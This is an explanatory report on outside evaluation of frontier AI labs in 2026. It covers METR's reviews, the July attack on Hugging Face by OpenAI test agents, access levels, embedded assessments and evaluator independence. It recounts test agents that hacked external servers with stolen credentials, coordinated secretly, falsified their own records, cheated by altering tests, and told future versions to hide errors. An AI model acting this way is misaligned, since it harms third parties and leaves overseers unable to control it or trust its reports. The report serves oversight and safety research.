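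METR had far better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data as part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

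The wider study took about 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had warned in May about this kind of self-report, so the benchmark trend is stronger evidence that progress has sped up, but it cannot show by itself how much of the speedup is due to AI.

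Anthropic redacted many of the details. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. The public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic on much of this, which is an improvement, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

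METR published its March and May reviews when Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and both times the model's record in use helped persuade METR. A developer that wants to release a much more capable model has no such record for it. A review meant to inform the release decision would have to rely on the developer's evidence and whatever tests outsiders had managed to run beforehand.

### One assessment of four companies

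When METR reviews a risk report, the developer has already chosen which questions to answer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question itself. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, in which the agents would run without the company's permission and outside its control. The report, a pilot published in May, covers the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

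According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing its overall findings.

It organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means** are the harmful actions that agents could take. Agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, as Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports, and METR knew of no company that strictly required humans to oversee what they did.
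- **Motive** is why agents might try. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people they worked for, or both. On the hardest test tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.
- **Opportunity** depends on how well a company watches its agents, and outside stress tests of internal monitoring have found weaknesses.

METR concluded that agents at each of the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity for at least a "minimal" rogue deployment, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of the report, METR said only that agents "plausibly" had all three, did not think they could make a rogue deployment highly robust, and excluded indirect ways AI might undermine human control from its assessment.

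The evidence of motive is the hardest to interpret. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 44 incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. An agent that cheats on a hard task may only be trying to complete it, which is very different from trying to escape its developer's control. Two months after the report, however, OpenAI's agents did a great deal of harm while apparently aiming for little more than a passing score.

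### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. But the benchmark's creators estimate that the specified vulnerability does not work for about 30% to 40% of the programs, which means many agents had an impossible task.

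*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. About 95% of the agents they studied were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against cyberattacks switched off.

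There had been a warning. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the internal system from which agents installed software. Agents were already leaving messages for one another there, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. On 4 July their heavy use of the system caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy and approved new experiments on 7 July. The agents started communicating again the next day:

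- **8 July:** An agent with an impossible task set up a new message board and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.
- **9 July:** The agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. One agent with a large remaining budget began to assign work to others, eventually involving hundreds of them.
- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them.
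- **11 July:** Agents began to extract files from Hugging Face's servers and, by the afternoon, could run their own programs there. Hundreds more joined in.
- **12 July:** A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main organisers of the attack. The investigators do not know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained.

The agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they had calculated. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, but OpenAI had never set one up.

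About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

The agents often recognised that they were doing something outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as part of its reason for carrying on. A few showed more restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

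The agents also cooperated more than their own interests required. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the others. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and the investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer much more than any human.

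In a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot. The incident shows that agents can coordinate a serious attack without long-term aims of their own, and it does not show that these agents had any. The setup contributed to the attack, since OpenAI had launched thousands of agents in parallel, many with impossible tasks and enough budget to run for days.

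### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed to a two-day inquiry. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total, and each visit changed their findings.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | They could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
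| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Agents had falsified some of their records, and the investigators could trace most of the large projects |

On the second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then collected many more transcripts, using a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. When the investigators repeated the exercise with 100 messages, they traced 99 to an agent in the new set. Many transcripts still had small gaps, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

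The inquiry would have missed the falsified records if it had ended after the two days originally planned. OpenAI's staff had also selected the first sets of transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which was a reasonable way to find the attack but a poor basis for judging how agents behaved in general.

Even with better data, the three investigators could not read everything, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They had AI agents search and summarise the transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits over the six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but admit that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

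One of the AI agents left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

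All of these AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their counts of messages and participants are therefore more trustworthy than their account of the agents' motives. For example, an AI agent that sorted the reasons of 100 attackers reported that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, but the investigators had no time to check this result carefully.

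OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

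The published report leaves out some numbers and details of how OpenAI trained the research model. It also quotes 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version quoted over 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about the text.

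One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. The criticism is fair about the investigation's scope. But OpenAI twice gave the investigators more time and data than it had promised, and the report would have been much less informative otherwise.

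### What a full investigation would need

METR had published its ideas about such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a two-part inquiry. Investigators would first establish what the agents did and why, then look for the root cause in the model's training. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

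The August inquiry was of the narrower kind:

| Question METR wanted answered | Did the August inquiry cover it? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Yes |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Yes |
| Did they hide their actions or work together? | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly: GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters were off, but the inquiry did not assess how well safeguards worked |
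| Was the incident part of a wider pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
| Did particular training runs cause the behaviour? | No |
| Would the developer's planned changes fix the cause? | No |

Investigators would need much more access to answer the remaining questions, which matter most for preventing another incident. To find out whether the agents would have gone further, for instance, they would have to rerun the research model in new situations. To find the cause in training, they would need the training records and probably earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's staff can do this work, but nobody outside the company has confirmed their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

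A full investigation also needs records that the agents could not have changed. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security. Otherwise, the evidence of the most serious misbehaviour might be the least reliable.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during security tests. It is in a stronger position there than it was at OpenAI in August. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish findings about incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

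With this access, METR could check whether Anthropic has found all the incidents, since the company's first search missed one. It could also check Anthropic's revised explanation of why Claude Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

METR's November study of the pace of Anthropic's research was separate from this work, as The Indian Express points out. METR had not published a report on the Anthropic incidents as of 23 November 2026.

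## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator's access limits what it can conclude. METR and Redwood Research could trace most of the attack on Hugging Face only after OpenAI had given them about a thousand more transcripts. What the public learns depends on a separate permission to publish. A developer can grant broad access but restrict publication, or the reverse.

### Kinds of access

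*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. Staff and computing power matter too.

Access to the model ranges from a closed box to an open one:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought.
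- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal activity and fine-tune it.

Access to a model's output probabilities can save evaluators many attempts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will begin its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure". An evaluator who sees only the answers may need hundreds of attempts to estimate that figure, but with access to the probabilities can read it directly after one.

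Whether to switch off a model's safeguards is a separate choice from whether to let evaluators see its internals. An evaluator that sees only the answers of a helpful-only model still has black-box access.

Evaluators are more likely to notice what a developer overlooked if they can see its training data, the results of its own tests, and how its safeguards work. Talking to staff can help even more, because they can answer questions that a document's author didn't think of. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

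Some evaluators have had no time with a model before its release, while others have had more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets an evaluator design its own tests, fix the ones that don't work and run them again, but it takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Evaluators are also limited by computing power. An evaluator with millions of transcripts and no budget for analysing them will read very few.

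Too little of one kind of access can keep evaluators from making good use of the others. For example, an evaluator may learn less from two days of white-box access than from two months of black-box access.

### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They believe the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

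| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can support | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Basic assurance, and proof of any vulnerability it finds | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Better-targeted tests, and so stronger claims about what a model cannot do | A large jump in capability |
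| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Actual arrangements don't always fit these levels. A developer might share detailed training records but only let the evaluator send requests to the model. More access doesn't guarantee a better evaluation, since the evaluator still has to use it well.

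### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend largely on how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
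| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | As AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues thought that the technology and organisations needed for the top two levels did not exist. AAL-4 is very hard to reach because an auditor can check the records it receives, but to rule out deception it must also know that no important records are missing. For example, a company might have trained a model that appears in none of the records it provided.

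Even sound audit findings can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all benefit if developers accepted more auditing. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but it hardly affects the distinction between the levels.

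### Checking whether training rewarded deception

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. The first is that training gave the model no incentive to undermine its own, or its successors', alignment and control mechanisms. A developer might also make the broader claim that its training did not reward deception.

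Training can reward deception without anyone intending it. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, cannot, and changes the tests so that the program appears to work. If an automatic grader gives it full marks, training makes the model slightly more likely to do it again.

At AL1, an evaluator can only give the model tasks and see whether it lies. If it lies, the habit might have come from rewards or from the text the model trained on earlier. If it doesn't, the evaluator still knows very little about what happened in training.

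At AL2, the developer might describe its training tasks and grading rules. The evaluator could then look for rules that a model could satisfy by fooling the grader, and test whether the model tries. This could show that the grader could have rewarded deception during training, but not how often it did.

At AL3, the evaluator could get the training records themselves, including what the model did in each attempt and the score it received. Only these records are direct evidence about the claim. White-box access to the finished model adds comparatively little, so an evaluator who had to choose between them should ask for the records.

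Even then, it could read only a sample. Finding no rewarded deception in 3,000 randomly chosen attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.1%. In a hypothetical training run with ten million attempts, that rate would mean 10,000 rewarded deceptions. But a single clear case would refute the claim as stated.

The sample also has to come from complete records. At AAL-1, the evaluator would largely have to trust the developer that the records are complete. At AAL-2, it could draw the sample itself and compare the records with what engineers say in interviews. A developer determined to hide a training run could still leave it out, and only AAL-4 would rule this out. For now, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that it had found little or no rewarded deception in particular runs, assuming the developer provided honest records.

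Apollo Research is due to test its narrower version of the claim at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query mid-training checkpoints. This is the right material for the question, although OpenAI restricts it to agreed models and periods.

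There may well be problems for outside evaluators to find. According to UA.News, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

### The case against deep access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters learns how to get past them, and a criminal could use that knowledge if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues also point out that someone could use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design.

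An evaluator that works with several developers might unintentionally tell one what it has learned from another. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has tried to break these worries into risks that developers and evaluators can deal with one at a time. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, with support from Google. They list seven risks:

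- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or access keys
- access that persists when it should have ended.

The paper then rates how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from sending requests to reaching the developer's computing infrastructure. This lets a developer choose precautions for the access an evaluator needs instead of refusing access entirely. The precautions may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the paper assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Many follow familiar security principles, such as granting only the access a task requires and ending it on a fixed date.

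RUSI also wants the field to agree on common names for levels of access, shared security standards and a way to update both as threats change. The severity ratings are expert judgments, not estimates from past incidents. They cover only closed models that private organisations evaluate.

### METR's two security incidents

METR's own experience shows that the danger is real. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was open to the internet but required a login. The researcher had written the software with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits on public models.

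METR failed to notice partly because its large evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing and produce many odd error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query its unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher discovered and reported the flaw. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it too.

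METR called both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

Sensitive output ended up in the wrong database even though METR already had detailed confidentiality rules. In February, METR (2026) had described six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename for each unreleased model, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model may see its output. METR also warns its staff not to bet on public prediction markets when they may have inside information on the subject.

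The incidents support moving evaluators into the developer's offices as much as they support restricting evaluators' access, because both incidents involved systems that the developers did not control. When one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitors in July and August, they worked under escort on OpenAI-owned devices that never left the premises. An attacker who broke into METR could not have used those devices. However, evaluators who work on site still remember what they have seen, and METR now has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

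### The September pledges and the arrangements that followed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers bring outside evaluators into their companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access".

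Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch article, describes a three-tier system. SecureBio and others in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

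On 16 November, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with Anthropic's tiers and with the summer test of OpenAI's monitors.

| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, top tier: METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, broadly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information |
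| Anthropic, middle tier | Not stated | More information than the lowest tier | Not stated | No approval needed |
| Anthropic, lowest tier: SecureBio and others | Not stated | Limited | Narrow reviews | Anthropic's permission needed |
| OpenAI: METR and Redwood Research | Two people, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Weaknesses in the internal monitors | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
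| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
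| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Analysis of models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

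METR's role at Anthropic differs greatly from its role at OpenAI. At Anthropic, it can examine the company's practices as well as its models. At OpenAI, it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it has also "preliminarily agreed" to a broader test of its monitors, if the two organisations can settle the scope.

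Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it looks more like specialist help than an outside check, because its main readers are the people at OpenAI whose work Goodfire examines.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disputed the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks have whole teams of examiners with decades of experience, whereas six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He is right that METR will leave a lot unread, but six people who choose where to look can still find serious problems.

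### Who controls a published report

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what evaluators examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* claims editorial control, and Transluce does decide what to conclude. However, OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access and can ask it to remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

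Apollo's terms also restrict when it can publish what people tell it. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that some information was missing but not what it was.

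The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumours. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing statement out of a report when no written record supports it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such gaps "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right and plans to list what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined. METR can do more at Anthropic, where it can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

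This is an improvement on OpenAI's summer exercise, in which OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood Research while the public got a summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose redactions independently, though they expected greater transparency in future.

Given the risks of internal deployment, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it discovers something alarming, it can tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it can't tell the public.

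Evaluators may also hold back when nobody has asked them to. In its report on four companies, METR acknowledged setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, trying not to invite comparisons between the companies, and leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, but called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to evaluators and the public.

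### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI's pilots do not provide employee-like access. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Von Arx noted that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, although OpenAI promises both Apollo and Transluce discussions with researchers who can provide context, according to the terms thezvi quotes.

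In October, METR said that for independent experiments it would ideally want the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer to this standard, so OpenAI can't easily argue that no developer could offer it.

According to thezvi, the most important omission is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR will study what models do, and a finding that models behaved well would not show whether OpenAI's staff had run every test they promised.

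OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, wrote that the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro reports that OpenAI also pointed to its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments are weaker than Altman's promise, which thezvi says the announcement did not mention.

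There is some evidence that OpenAI means to go further. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and examine how test results affect release decisions. The two organisations have not settled the details.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, even on the narrower questions. The limits would mainly weaken a favourable result, because Apollo would have to explain how much it could not check.

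### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and broken its trust, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that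 OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond this.

The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

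On 8 October, the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between the evaluators and its staff. OpenAI responded that it agreed with the recommendations.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. An employer may have legitimate reasons for keeping that private, but without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the accusation is true.

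Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four evaluators it chose in November. All three researchers nevertheless considered the November terms unacceptable. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

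Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could make embedded evaluations less informative. Employees who don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so many may say as little as possible. Apollo's terms also require its team to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on the approved list, which makes it hard for that employee to report a problem in confidence.

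## Independence: who pays and who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish may still soften its findings if the developer pays it, chose it for the job or might not invite it back. Developers and evaluators say they want independent evaluations, but independence has several parts, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

### Four parts of independence

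- Money: does the evaluator's income depend on the developer? This includes fees for the evaluation, any other business between the two, and shares that the evaluator or its staff own.
- Selection: who chooses the evaluator, and who can replace it?
- Career ties: have the evaluator's staff worked for the developer, or do they hope to?
- Future access: does the evaluator need the developer's permission for its next evaluation?

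The prospect of losing future contracts or access can influence an evaluator's report without anyone offering a bribe. As an invented example, suppose future contracts with a developer are worth $10 million to an evaluator, and a harsh report would lower its chance of getting them from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator $3 million on average, even if the developer never complained about it. A nonprofit that charges nothing can face similar pressure if a harsh report puts its future access at risk.

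Assessors with career ties to AI companies often have financial ties to them too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some of the best assessors will come from AI companies and may still hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Others may later take jobs at a company they once assessed.

A developer can control which people work on an evaluation, as well as which organization does it. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team in many of its November 2026 arrangements.

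### METR: no fees, but a need for invitations

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, including model evaluations, reviews of developers' reports and investigations. It does accept free access and computing credits from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Credits are less worrying than fees because METR cannot pay salaries with them. But without credits, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not have analysed so many transcripts in six days. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could use the credits, and raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. A developer that disliked an investigation could slow it considerably by refusing a request to raise the limit.

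Wijk and colleagues faced a pressure unrelated to money, as they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in future. They explained in a footnote to their report that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that such concerns affected their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they stood by their conclusions.

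The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different. The footnote also shows why refusing payment is not enough to make an evaluator independent. The investigators wanted more incidents to receive an outside investigation, and because that is a good aim, an honest evaluator may find this pressure harder to resist than the offer of a fee. Removing the pressure would require giving evaluators a right of access that developers could not withdraw.

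METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR has also advised developers on their safety policies, so it may sometimes have to judge a policy it helped shape.

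### Faculty and Goodfire: commercial ties

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, led by its specialist AI business, Faculty, would work inside Anthropic to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

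Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. The two were already business partners, having formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. If Faculty reported that Claude was too unreliable to run a company's software, Accenture might find it harder to sell projects based on Claude. This conflict of interest would remain even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

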